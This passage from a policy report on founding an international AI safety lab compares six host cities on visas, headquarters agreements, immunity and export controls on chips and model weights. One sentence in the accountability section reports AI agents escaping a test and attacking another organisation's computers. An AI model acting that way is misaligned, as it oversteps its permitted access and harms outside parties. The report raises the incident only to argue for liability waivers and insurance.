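| London | Global Talent visa | 2–3 months | At once | 3 years for her, 5 for him |
| Paris | Talent permit | 2–3 months | At once | 5 years, with French |
| Montreal | Global Talent Stream | 2–3 months | At once, with an open permit | 2–4 years, usually with French |
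| Zurich | Residence permit | 2–4 months | At once | 5–10 years |
| Singapore | Employment Pass | 1–2 months | Only with his own work pass | No fixed wait |

San Francisco is the hardest of the six for this couple. Her visa depends on the lab being exempt from the lottery, and she would need an interview at an American consulate in India. *H-1B registrations tumble 38% in FY27* (Financial Express) reports delays there. The lab could help her husband by starting a green-card petition for her immediately. She might wait more than ten years for the card, but the petition can be approved within months, and he could then apply for a work permit.

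During those years, she could stay only while an employer sponsored her. H-1B workers who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, and the Trump administration is trying to abolish that grace period, according to Business Today's *H 1B visa registrations plunge 92%*. This could make a safety researcher more reluctant to argue with her employer or leave for a better project.

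The Bay Area would look better if she had done her PhD at Stanford. She would already be in the United States, so the $100,000 payment would not normally apply to her. The current rules would also let her work for up to three years after graduating, so her employer could enter her in the lottery several times. Her husband would still have trouble working, because the partners of foreign students can't take jobs.

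In London, the Royal Society or another reviewing body may decide that she doesn't show exceptional promise. The lab could sponsor her for an ordinary Skilled Worker visa instead, which would also let her husband work but would tie her to the lab. In Paris, she would only have to prove that she had the degree and the hosting agreement. Paris is therefore the safest choice for this couple if the lab has official approval and they are willing to learn French.

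A spouse's right to work can matter more than differences in rent and tax. On the same $200,000 salary, a family with one income and a two-year-old had $63,000 more left over in Singapore than in London. If the researcher's husband earned £60,000 in London, he would take home about $61,000, almost closing the gap if he had no job in Singapore. If an employer in Singapore sponsored him, the family would again have much more left over there.

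Unmarried couples would have fewer options. The US dependant's visa and the family version of the French talent permit require marriage, while Britain and Canada also accept unmarried couples who can prove a lasting relationship.

### Evidence that the rules change behaviour

Between 21 September 2025 and 24 May 2026, American employers filed 91.2% fewer initial H-1B petitions for workers abroad than in the same period a year earlier, according to official data in Financial Express' *H-1B $100,000 fee hits TCS, Infosys as consular petitions fall 91%*. A fall this large and sudden is hard to explain without the $100,000 payment. IBTimes UK's *Judge Halts Trump Visa Restrictions* reports that very few employers paid it.

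The payment is only one possible cause of the decline in lottery registrations, which fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 to about 211,600, according to Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring*. Registrations had already dropped from a peak of 758,994 in the 2024 fiscal year, well before the payment. The new preference for higher salaries also discouraged employers with lower-paid candidates. An immigration lawyer quoted in the article thinks that AI tools reduced demand too, and Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, points to Indian firms hiring more people locally in the United States.

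Comparing employers gives weak evidence that the payment mattered. Registrations fell by 91% at Infosys, an Indian outsourcing company that had filed 89% of its recent initial petitions for people abroad, and by 28% at Amazon Web Services, where that share was 12%. However, outsourcing companies tend to offer lower salaries than Amazon, so the new lottery would have hurt them more even without the payment.

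Employers still filled all 85,000 places for the year, and the share of selected candidates with an American master's degree or higher rose from 57% to 71.5%. The two policies seem to have affected who got visas more than how many were granted. Under these rules, a lab in the Bay Area could still have hired foreign graduates of Stanford or Berkeley, but it would have struggled to recruit from Bangalore or Zurich.

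The French figures are much weaker evidence. According to provisional data cited by Interface, France issued 15.9% fewer visas to salaried workers in 2025 than in 2024. Long-term talent visas fell by 7.9% overall, but those in the skills and talent category, which includes scientists, rose by 1.4%. France had relaxed a tax on employers who hire from outside the EU, which should, if anything, have increased recruitment. Interface links the country's difficulties to a shortage of finance. Slower hiring could explain the fall in visas even if researchers' views of French immigration law have not changed.

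In 2023 Canada offered H-1B holders an easier route to a work permit, and applicants took all 10,000 places within two days. But applying was cheap and didn't oblige anyone to move, so many people probably wanted the permit in case they lost their American jobs. If Canada repeated the offer, a lab in Montreal could expect plenty of interest from California, but it shouldn't count anyone as a recruit until they sign a contract.

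## Headquarters agreements and the legal status of the lab

A headquarters agreement is the treaty in which a host state grants an international organisation its privileges and immunities. It binds only the host, so a lab with offices in three countries would need three agreements.

Switzerland's agreement with CERN, the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), is eight pages long. France's agreement with the fusion project ITER, published in the Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (2008), is longer, mainly because ITER is a nuclear site and France wanted to keep control over its safety.

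### What the clauses do

Both agreements start by recognising the organisation as a legal person, which can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. Without this status, one of the member governments would have to sign the lab's lease and its access agreements with AI companies, and the other members would depend on that government to honour them.

CERN is immune from every kind of lawsuit in Switzerland unless its council or the council's delegate waives the immunity. ITER's immunity has more exceptions. For example, someone injured by an ITER vehicle can sue, and a creditor with a final court order can collect part of an employee's salary. The companies that lend models to an AI safety lab may be the most likely to sue it. If a model leaked, a company could not make a fully immune lab pay for the damage. Companies would probably want a contract that sends such disputes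 to arbitration and waives the lab's immunity if the lab loses.

Swiss officials can't enter CERN's premises without the director-general's consent. Switzerland and CERN agreed, in letters reproduced by the Swiss Federal Council (1974), that this rule covers buildings, enclosed land and underground installations. It presumably doesn't cover an employee's flat, which is one reason to keep unreleased models off home computers. The CERN agreement also protects every document that CERN owns or holds. A company's model on the lab's servers might count as such a document, but the agreement was written in 1955, without model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in mind. The lab's agreement should name model weights and cover rented servers too.

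French officials also need consent to enter ITER, but the director-general is deemed to have given it for agreed inspections and in a fire. The agreement initially set a minimum of five and a maximum of ten nuclear safety inspections a year. A host could ask for similar visits to check how an AI lab guards dangerous models. A maximum number of visits would matter as much as a minimum, because it would stop a hostile government from using inspections to disrupt the lab's work.

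France exempts ITER salaries from income tax, but not ITER pensions. It still counts the exempt salary when it sets the tax rate on other income, so a couple may pay more tax on a partner's French earnings. ITER and its staff are also exempt from French social contributions on ITER pay. Employer contributions would add $19 million a year to the wage bill of a 200-person lab in Paris, and the same exemption would remove most of that. ITER's staff lose French benefits in return, so the lab would have to spend some of the savings on its own health and pension schemes. According to the ITER Organization, France only approved an arrangement for staff to join the French pension system voluntarily in 2013.

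Swiss immigration limits don't apply to CERN's staff, and Switzerland must ease entry for anyone CERN invites on official business, whatever their nationality. At ITER, staff need a special identity card but no work or residence permit. Their spouses can work without a permit, and so can children who arrived as minors, though the usual rules for entering professions such as medicine still apply. Visiting researchers get the same treatment while they work for ITER, which would be useful for a lab that trains newcomers.

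Each host kept some power to protect itself. Switzerland can take any precaution its security requires, and must contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow. ITER must obey French law on nuclear safety, working conditions, the environment and protection against malicious acts. If ITER breaks those rules, France must normally tell it what to correct and by when. After that, France can impose protective measures and, in an emergency, suspend operations. It can act immediately if the danger is serious and imminent.

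The French procedure would be better for an AI safety lab. The word "security" is so broad that a government could use it against an awkward test result or an unpopular researcher, whereas under ITER's rules the host must first identify a breach. Neither agreement settles how far export controls would apply to an AI lab.

Disputes between CERN and Switzerland go to a three-member tribunal. Each side picks one member, and those two choose the president. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice makes the appointment. Either side can end their agreement on two years' notice if talks on revising it fail. ITER's agreement lasts as long as the project's founding treaty, which has an initial term of 35 years, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The lab should ask for a term like ITER's, because two years' notice would not be much better than the 16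 months the European Medicines Agency had between the vote for Amsterdam and its move.

### What each host's law allows

A government can promise privileges in a treaty, but its own law determines how it grants them.

| Host | Main law | Which organisations qualify | Who grants the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | International Organizations Immunities Act, 1945 | Bodies the country has joined by treaty or under an act of Congress, and a few that Congress has named | The president |
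| Britain | International Organisations Act, 1968 | Bodies whose members include Britain and another state | Ministers, once both houses of Parliament approve |
| Switzerland | Host State Act, 2007 | Intergovernmental organisations and some bodies that resemble them | The Federal Council, which is the Swiss cabinet |
| Canada | Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act, 1991 | Intergovernmental bodies with at least two member states, with or without a treaty | The cabinet |
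| France | A separate agreement for each major organisation | Decided case by case | The government, usually with parliament's approval |
| Singapore | International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) Act, 1948 | Mainly bodies that Singapore and other states have joined | The government |

The American act gives the lab the least security. Under the U.S. Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* (2016), the president can limit an organisation's privileges or revoke its status without Congress's agreement, for abuse "or for any other reason". President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations in January 2026, so a lab in California would have reason to worry about this power. A ratified treaty with its own immunity clauses would be safer, but would need support from two-thirds of the Senate.

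The act's property tax exemption is also limited to taxes that Congress imposes. It helps in Washington, where Congress has authority over local taxes, but not in San Francisco. The lab would need a treaty or California law to exempt its building there.

In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court narrowed the immunity that the American act provides. Farmers and fishermen in Gujarat, India, had sued the corporation, part of the World Bank Group, over pollution from a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance with a $450 million loan. The act grants organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. That immunity was almost total in 1945, when the act passed, but people can now sue foreign governments over many commercial activities in the United States. The court ruled seven to one that organisations have only the narrower immunity that foreign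 governments have today, according to the text published by FindLaw. The ruling overturned decades of precedent (Perkins and Pei, 2019, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*).

The villagers still lost, because lower courts later found that their case was essentially about conduct in India. A California landlord or cloud-computing company with an unpaid bill would have a much better chance against the lab. The founding governments could avoid most of the uncertainty by specifying the lab's immunity in its charter, since the Supreme Court also confirmed that an organisation's charter can set a different level of immunity.

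To host the lab, Britain would have to be a member of the organisation, and ministers couldn't grant it more legal privileges than the treaty requires. The founding governments would therefore need to write generous terms into the treaty itself. Canada can recognise a body that several governments set up without a treaty, so a lab in Montreal could get its legal status sooner. Quebec would have to agree separately to exempt it from provincial taxes. The ITER Organization explains that it needed a separate agreement with France because France was not itself a party to the ITER treaty. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had joined on behalf of its members. The safety lab could also need a separate agreement with France if the European Union joined instead of France.

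Swiss law is probably the most convenient of the six. The Federal Council can conclude a headquarters agreement without a vote in parliament, and its officials have negotiated many of them in Geneva. A lab in Zurich would have the same advantages as one in Geneva.

### Entry and tax for staff

An employee of a recognised international organisation can enter the United States on a G-4 visa, which has no annual cap or lottery and isn't subject to the $100,000 H-1B payment. The visa lasts as long as the job, and the spouse can apply for a work permit. For the Indian couple in the earlier example, San Francisco would go from the hardest of the six cities to a fairly easy one. But if the researcher left the lab, she would have to find another visa or leave the country, and her years there would not normally lead to a green card.

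The Swiss foreign ministry issues a legitimation card that replaces the residence permit and is not subject to the quotas. A spouse who finds a job can exchange the card for a special work permit, and the employer doesn't have to look for a Swiss or European candidate first. Britain exempts staff of recognised organisations from immigration control, and Canada lets accredited staff work without a permit. In Singapore, the lab should ask for a clause that allows partners to work, because the ordinary Employment Pass doesn't.

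The income-tax exemption is less generous to citizens of the host country. Switzerland's 1955 agreement exempts only CERN's foreign staff, and Canada has traditionally reserved the right to tax its own citizens. Montreal's first place in the earlier table of tax-free pay therefore applies to researchers from abroad, but may not to Canadians already at Mila.

Americans owe US tax wherever they work, but they owe less abroad. A single American earning $200,000 at the lab would pay about $37,000 in federal income tax in San Francisco, before state tax. In London or Zurich, she could exclude roughly the first $133,000 of her earnings from US tax and would pay about $12,000. The United Nations refunds the US tax its American staff pay and charges the cost to the United States. The lab could do the same if the United States were a member. If it were not, any refunds would in effect be payments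 from the lab's members to the US Treasury.

Foreigners with green cards have to give up the tax exemption if they want to keep permanent residence while working for an international organisation in the United States. Many experienced researchers in the Bay Area probably hold green cards, so a lab there would have fewer tax-exempt staff than foreign staff.

### When a host refuses entry

The United States promised in 1947 not to obstruct travel to the United Nations in New York, but it has refused visas several times. In 1988 it kept out Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly met in Geneva to hear him. It refused a visa to Iran's chosen ambassador in 2014. In 2025 it barred the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who addressed the Assembly by video. US officials have defended such refusals on grounds of security and terrorism, but the UN's lawyers generally read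 the 1947 agreement as permitting far fewer of them.

All of these people were political representatives, and governments have less reason to exclude an ordinary researcher. But the lab's staff would have less diplomatic support, and a refusal could end a research career, not just prevent a speech. American law also allows the Secretary of State to decide that an employee's presence is undesirable. The employee then loses the act's protection after having a reasonable time to leave.

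Arbitration may not help a researcher who is refused entry much, because a ruling could arrive long after the researcher had taken another job. The lab's agreement should set a deadline for each entry decision and require the host to justify any refusal to the lab's council. If refusals became frequent, the council should be able to move posts to another member state at the host's expense. That would give the host a financial reason to keep its promise to admit staff, though a government that believed someone was a spy would still refuse entry and pay for the move.

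### Two countries, one organisation

CERN shows that a second host country adds legal work. Its site extends from Switzerland into France, and the preamble to a later protocol, published by Overheid.nl (2007), lists a 1955 agreement with Switzerland and a 1965 agreement with France that was revised in 1972.

Even these agreements did not settle which country's law applied to outside firms whose staff worked on both sides of the border. CERN and its two hosts signed an agreement on this in October 2010, according to a Swiss Federal Council message to parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2013) shows that French deputies were still considering whether to approve it in March 2013. By then, CERN had operated across the border for more than four decades.

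If an AI lab had offices in London and Montreal, a security contractor who monitored both would work under two legal systems, and a researcher who moved between them would need a new legal status each time. A small access office in San Francisco would be simpler to set up as an American nonprofit that the lab controls. Its 18 staff would not have immunity or tax exemption, and the foreigners among them would need ordinary visas, but the lab would not have to wait for Congress or the president to act.

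Research can start before the main site's headquarters agreement takes effect. Governments chose ITER's site in June 2005, and the agreement with France took effect 34 months later, but France applied some of its tax provisions from 2006. Switzerland also backdated CERN's agreement, to about five months before the Swiss parliament approved it. Early staff can therefore start on ordinary visas and receive some of the benefits later, as long as the host has promised this in writing.

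### Lighter legal forms

The Centre for Future Generations thinks a treaty organisation would take too long. It asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six institutions as legal models, including CERN, Euratom and Imec, a Belgian research centre. The Good Lobby recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research body that governments and companies can fund together. Its model was EuroHPC, which buys and runs European supercomputers and began operating ten months after the European Commission proposed it.

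The process took longer than the ten months suggest. The Commission ran EuroHPC until it became autonomous in September 2020, more than two and a half years after the proposal. EuroHPC also had trouble hiring. The Centre for Future Generations cites the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the difficulty of finding specialists.

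The Centre for Future Generations says that a Joint Undertaking can in principle set its own terms of employment, and that EuroHPC chose to restrict its hiring. But EuroHPC's founding regulation applies the EU's standard staff rules, so for a lab to pay more, governments would need to agree on different rules when they set it up.

At JET, an older Joint Undertaking that ran a European fusion experiment near Oxford, British staff worked for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, while many of their colleagues had better-paid European contracts. The British staff sued, and in 2004 an EU court ordered compensation. If the safety lab borrowed staff from national institutes, it could face the same dispute over pay.

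A Joint Undertaking would also nearly settle the choice of city, because an EU body would need its seat in the EU and Paris is the only one of the six candidates there. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join through the EU's research programme, but the United States has no similar arrangement. This legal form therefore suits a European lab with a few close partners, but makes very little sense if the United States is meant to be a full member.

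A Swiss foundation with privileges is more flexible. Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, is a private foundation under Swiss law. In 2009, Switzerland recognised it as an international institution and gave it privileges much like those of a treaty organisation. Its board includes representatives of governments, UN agencies and vaccine manufacturers, as well as independent members. A safety lab could copy the legal form but should leave AI companies off the board, because it would be testing their products.

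Founders can create a foundation within months, and no parliament has to ratify it, but no treaty obliges governments to keep funding it. Its privileges also apply only in Switzerland unless other countries recognise it, as they sometimes do. The U.S. Code, for example, lists the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, another Swiss foundation, among the organisations with privileges in the United States.

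The lab could also start as a foundation and become a treaty organisation later. The Square Kilometre Array began in 2011 as a British non-profit company, which hired staff and designed the telescope. Governments signed a treaty in March 2019, it came into force in January 2021, and the new organisation then took over from the company. An AI safety lab should do the same, so that a director and a few teams could start work while diplomats negotiated. The governments would need to agree in advance that staff could transfer without losing pay or seniority. They would also need to set a date for finishing the treaty, because a foundation that worked well enough might remove the pressure to finish it.

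### Accountability to staff and outsiders

CERN's status gives it some protection from political pressure, as Chatham House notes, but immunity only stops a host state from sending in the police, not a member from withholding money. Immunity also makes it harder for people with a genuine complaint to get a hearing. A sacked employee can't normally go to a local employment court, and national laws that protect whistleblowers may not bind the lab.

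Staff of international organisations can usually take employment disputes to an international tribunal. CERN, ITER and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory all use the one run by the International Labour Organization in Geneva. Courts have sometimes made immunity depend on whether staff have such an alternative. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two contractors wanted German courts to recognise them as employees of the European Space Agency. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the men could have used its appeals board. In 2005, France's highest civil court let a former employee sue the African Development Bank because the bank had not given him access to a tribunal.

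A tribunal for individual employees doesn't cover every dispute. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that unions could not sue the European Patent Office over limits on strikes, even though the tribunal that hears its employees' complaints doesn't hear cases from unions. Such a tribunal would also be a poor place for a researcher to report that the lab was hiding a dangerous result to please a company or a member state, because her complaint would be about public safety rather than her own contract. The founding treaty should give researchers an independent person to report to, outside the director's control, and forbid retaliation against them.

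A promise to settle claims does little for people outside the organisation if nobody can enforce it. The UN's convention on immunities contained such a promise when UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' legal claims, and American courts dismissed their lawsuit because the UN was immune.

Hosts of physics laboratories have therefore negotiated practical checks. France and ITER agreed on a protocol for labour inspections, which the French parliament approved in 2010, according to the ITER Organization. Also in 2010, CERN agreed with France and Switzerland on rules for radiation protection and the safety of its installations. Switzerland is also preparing planning rules for CERN's buildings, according to notes on Demokratis.

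An AI safety lab would pose little danger to its neighbours. Its tests would be most likely to harm distant organisations, because an AI agent could escape and attack their computers, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Following the model of ITER's exception for vehicle accidents, the lab's members could waive its immunity in advance for damage that its tests cause to other people's systems, and require it to carry insurance. Courts in the victim's country could then hear the claim, but the lab would remain immune from lawsuits to suppress its findings.

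## Export controls and access by foreign staff

Immunity would protect an AI safety lab from its host's courts, but the lab's suppliers would still have to follow export law. If an American company needs a licence to share a file with a Chinese citizen, it still needs one when she works for an international organisation. Export law can affect the chips a lab buys, the technical data and model weights its staff study, and the help they give to other people.

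The American rules matter most, wherever the lab is, because most leading models and chips are American. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. They apply to everything inside the United States and to American items anywhere in the world, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, requires a licence for only some of what the regulations cover, depending on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. Items that aren't on its control list can go to most countries without a licence.

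### Showing technology to a foreign colleague

When someone in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreigner, the regulations treat it as an export to the foreigner's country, even if the information never leaves the building. This is called a deemed export. A lab in San Francisco would need to answer five questions before it gave a file to a foreign employee:

1. Do the regulations cover the information? They leave out published work and the results of fundamental research.
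2. Is it technology or source code? Compiled software, which computers can run but people can't easily read, doesn't count.
3. Would she learn what it contains? Reading the file or discussing it at a whiteboard counts as a release, but holding a securely encrypted copy that she can't open doesn't.
4. Is she a foreign person in law? The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exclude US citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum.
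5. Would the lab need a licence to send the same information to her country? If so, it needs one to show it to her.

For this purpose, a researcher's country is the one where she most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A researcher from Shanghai who later became a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. The separate American rules on weapons technology are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they count every country where a person holds or has ever held citizenship, so she would also count as Chinese.

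The exception for green-card holders could conflict with the lab's tax exemption, because foreign staff in the United States can't keep both a green card and the tax exemption. A Chinese researcher who chose the tax exemption and lost her green card would become a foreign person under export rules, and the lab might then need a licence to let her read files she had been reading for years.

### Published work and fundamental research

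Information counts as published once anyone can get it without restriction, for example from a public website. A draft also counts if its author sends it to a co-author or a conference and intends to publish it. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which the researchers have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. Most university research on AI would qualify.

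The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a company gives a researcher controlled data for a fundamental research project, the data stay controlled.

The lab's contracts with AI companies could therefore affect which of its own staff may read its results. The rules let a research sponsor review a paper to make sure it doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Anthropic's right to make narrow redactions in METR's reports might fit this rule if the company counts as a sponsor, but OpenAI's ban on publishing some of Transluce's results probably doesn't. Results under such a ban could qualify once the ban ended. Until then, the lab would have to check whether they contained anything that needed a licence, though most safety findings probably wouldn't need one.

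### American technology in a foreign lab

American technology remains subject to American export rules at a lab abroad. If an employee in Zurich shows it to a Chinese colleague, the rules treat that as a re-export from Switzerland to China. But they also contain exemptions that only employers outside the United States can use.

One exemption covers regular employees who are nationals only of countries in a group of close American partners, as long as they see the technology in one of those countries or in the United States. The group includes Britain, France, Switzerland and Canada but not Singapore, so the exemption would cover a French engineer in Zurich but not in Singapore.

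Another exemption can cover a Chinese citizen. She must have a job that lasts at least a year or a long-term, full-time contract. The lab must have permission to receive the technology and procedures to stop it reaching the wrong people. She must also either hold a security clearance from the host government or be screened by the lab for "substantive contacts" with countries under American arms embargoes, which include China. British and Canadian employers have further options, based on diplomatic notes or letters their governments exchanged with Washington.

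The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that nationality alone does not disqualify someone. But the regulations presume that a person with substantive contacts might pass the technology on, and these include regular travel to China, a home there, and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. On a strict reading, someone who phones her parents in Wuhan every week has such contacts. The exemption would be more useful to someone who left China twenty years ago than to a recent graduate, and it would exclude a student on a four-month visit. The lab would also have to show its screening records to American investigators on request. The lab's members might object, because a headquarters agreement would normally protect those records even from the host country.

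Reports that the lab writes abroad can fall outside the regulations if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of their value. The limit is 10% for a few countries under heavier embargoes, and for some technologies any amount of controlled content brings a report under the regulations. To use the rule for technical information, the lab must file a one-time report and wait 30 days. Interpretability research seems hard to price, so the lab would do better to keep controlled data out of its reports.

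Wherever they work, US citizens can't support certain weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence agencies, even if they use no American technology. Other rules restrict their help with advanced chip production in China. An American in London could teach a Chinese colleague how to test a model for deception, but would need to be more careful with tests of whether a model can help design a pathogen, because detailed results could help a weapons programme.

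### The control on model weights

The United States first set out to control model weights directly in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The rule placed these weights in a new class, 4E091, for models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The bureau believed that no existing model met the criteria, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

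The class excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. It also excluded closed models built from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. As open models improved, the control would therefore have stopped applying to more closed models.

The rule even covered models that non-Americans had trained entirely outside the United States if they had used chips under American export controls, according to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists Britain, France and Canada among the countries that could expect approval, but not Switzerland or Singapore, so a lab in Zurich would have struggled to receive weights that a lab in London could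 get.

None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the bureau said it would withdraw the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed class 4E091 and its reach over foreign-trained models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department had shown that it could restrict a model without using the class. On 12 June 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

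Two weeks later, a second letter exempted some "trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic from the order on Mythos 5. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The government never published the order in the Federal Register.

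The order's legal basis is uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technology and partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The firm calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person worldwide. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that people could use software in the cloud without exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

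A control imposed by letter is worse for a safety lab than a published rule, even a strict one, because the lab can't plan for a letter that could stop half its experiments without warning. The lab could have planned around class 4E091, for example by choosing London over Zurich.

### Chips and remote computing

Singapore is the only one of the five foreign hosts where the lab would now need an American licence to install advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the licence requirement to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil in November because of the risk that chips sent there would be diverted to other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. A Singapore lab could rent computing from an American company's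 local data centre, or keep its own chips in another country.

Before the November rule, chips already needed licences for export to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But most lawyers thought Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had once advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over such services, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress had not passed it when the bureau issued the rule.

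The rule now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the limit. Owners also need permission if chips already in place start to serve such customers, even years after the sale (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

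This control depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on the user's nationality. A Chinese citizen at a London lab could use a thousand of the lab's chips without triggering it. A Beijing institute using the same chips for a joint project would probably trigger it, and the lab might trigger it by training a large model for a Chinese company. The lab would need to record whom each big computing job was for.

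The bureau also claims that its 2023 rules already banned some of this renting, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a retroactive prohibition. Yet in January 2026 the bureau had relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China itself, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Policy has moved in both directions within a year, so a lab shouldn't choose a city assuming that the current chip rules will last.

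### The other five hosts

The laws of the other five hosts mainly control where information goes. They require a licence to send listed technology abroad, by email or by letting someone in another country download it. None of the five hosts has a general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule.

| Host | Main export law | Showing listed data to a foreign colleague on site | Advanced American AI chips |
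|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Export Control Reform Act | Licence if her country would need one | No export involved |
| Britain | Export Control Order | Normally no licence | No licence for this destination |
| France | EU dual-use regulation | Normally no licence | No licence for this destination |
| Switzerland | Goods Control Act | Normally no licence | No licence for this destination |
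| Canada | Export and Import Permits Act | Normally no licence | No licence for this destination |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Normally no licence | Licence, unless the recipient is an American company |

The third column describes each host's own law. American technology in any of these countries also remains under the American rules on re-export.

There are exceptions for the most dangerous uses. In Britain, someone who knows that technology is meant for a foreign nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme needs a licence to share it, even inside the country. EU law restricts technical help for such weapons, and for some military uses, when it is given to visitors who live outside the EU. Because this rule depends on residence, it could apply to a professor from Beijing who spends a month in Paris but not to a Chinese citizen who lives there. Canada has a separate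 programme that controls who can handle certain defence goods and data inside the country. Other laws cover the screening of foreign researchers when they enter a country or a laboratory.

None of the five countries appears to list AI model weights as a controlled technology. But France, Britain and Canada have each added quantum computers and some chip technology to their national control lists since 2024, and they could add weights the same way.

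These laws would apply more often to a lab with several sites than to a lab with one. A team in Paris could send most listed technology to Munich freely, because both are in the EU, but sending it to Montreal would be an export. Governments often issue general licences for friendly countries, which reduce the delay but still require the lab to keep records. Under the American rules, storing securely encrypted files at another site wouldn't count as an export, as long as the site wasn't in China or another embargoed country. The restrictions would apply again when a foreign colleague opened the files.

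### One researcher, three kinds of material

Suppose the lab employs a Chinese citizen who has no green card or other permanent residence abroad. An American company has permission to send the lab a technical file that would need a licence to go to China. In San Francisco, she can't read the file until the bureau grants a licence that covers her. In London or Zurich, the lab could apply for a similar licence or, if she passes the screening, use the exemption for regular employees. British and Swiss law would normally let her read the file there, but would treat taking it to Beijing on a laptop as an export. So for this file, London and Zurich are somewhat easier than San Francisco.

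She then runs a model whose weights anyone can download. The American regulations don't cover published weights, so she can do this in all three cities. She can also publish what she finds. If she modifies the model in San Francisco and the lab keeps the new weights secret, the regulations cover them, but that alone doesn't mean she needs a licence to use them.

Last, she studies an American developer's unreleased weights. No entry on the control list has covered weights as such since November 2026, so she probably needs no licence in any of the three cities unless the company knows of a forbidden use or the government has sent it a letter requiring one. An order like the one in June, which applied to every foreign person, would stop her and her British and Swiss colleagues in all three cities. The company may still refuse to give a Chinese citizen access to its weights, even if there is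 an export licence.

For the most important material, the choice between these cities affects a foreign employee's legal position little, and the lab's standing with the American government matters more. A lab on the list of trusted partners in late June could have kept its foreign staff working on Mythos 5. Mythos later remained limited to American institutions, so a small American nonprofit controlled by the lab, like the access office suggested for the Bay Area, might have been more likely to get approval than the main site in London.

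### What a treaty could secure

American export rules already contain licence exceptions for some shipments to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Euratom and the body that inspects chemical weapons sites. The diplomatic notes behind the British and Canadian exemptions show that the United States will also accept another government's vetting of staff. A safety lab could ask for a licence exception that names the lab and covers employees of any nationality who have been cleared through an agreed process.

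The lab should ask for the exception to be written into the regulations. A letter is quicker, as the June exemption showed, but the department can withdraw it just as quickly. A treaty could also require the United States to give notice before any withdrawal and explain it to the lab's council. The United States would almost certainly keep a right to act at once in an emergency, so the lab should also ask for the right to finish, in a secure room, tests already under way. The American government would find all this easier to grant to a lab of allies than to one that includes China.

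An American exception would lift only American export controls. If the lab had sites in London and Montreal, Britain and Canada would each have to allow transfers between the two sites, preferably in the founding treaty.

### Whether leaving the United States helps

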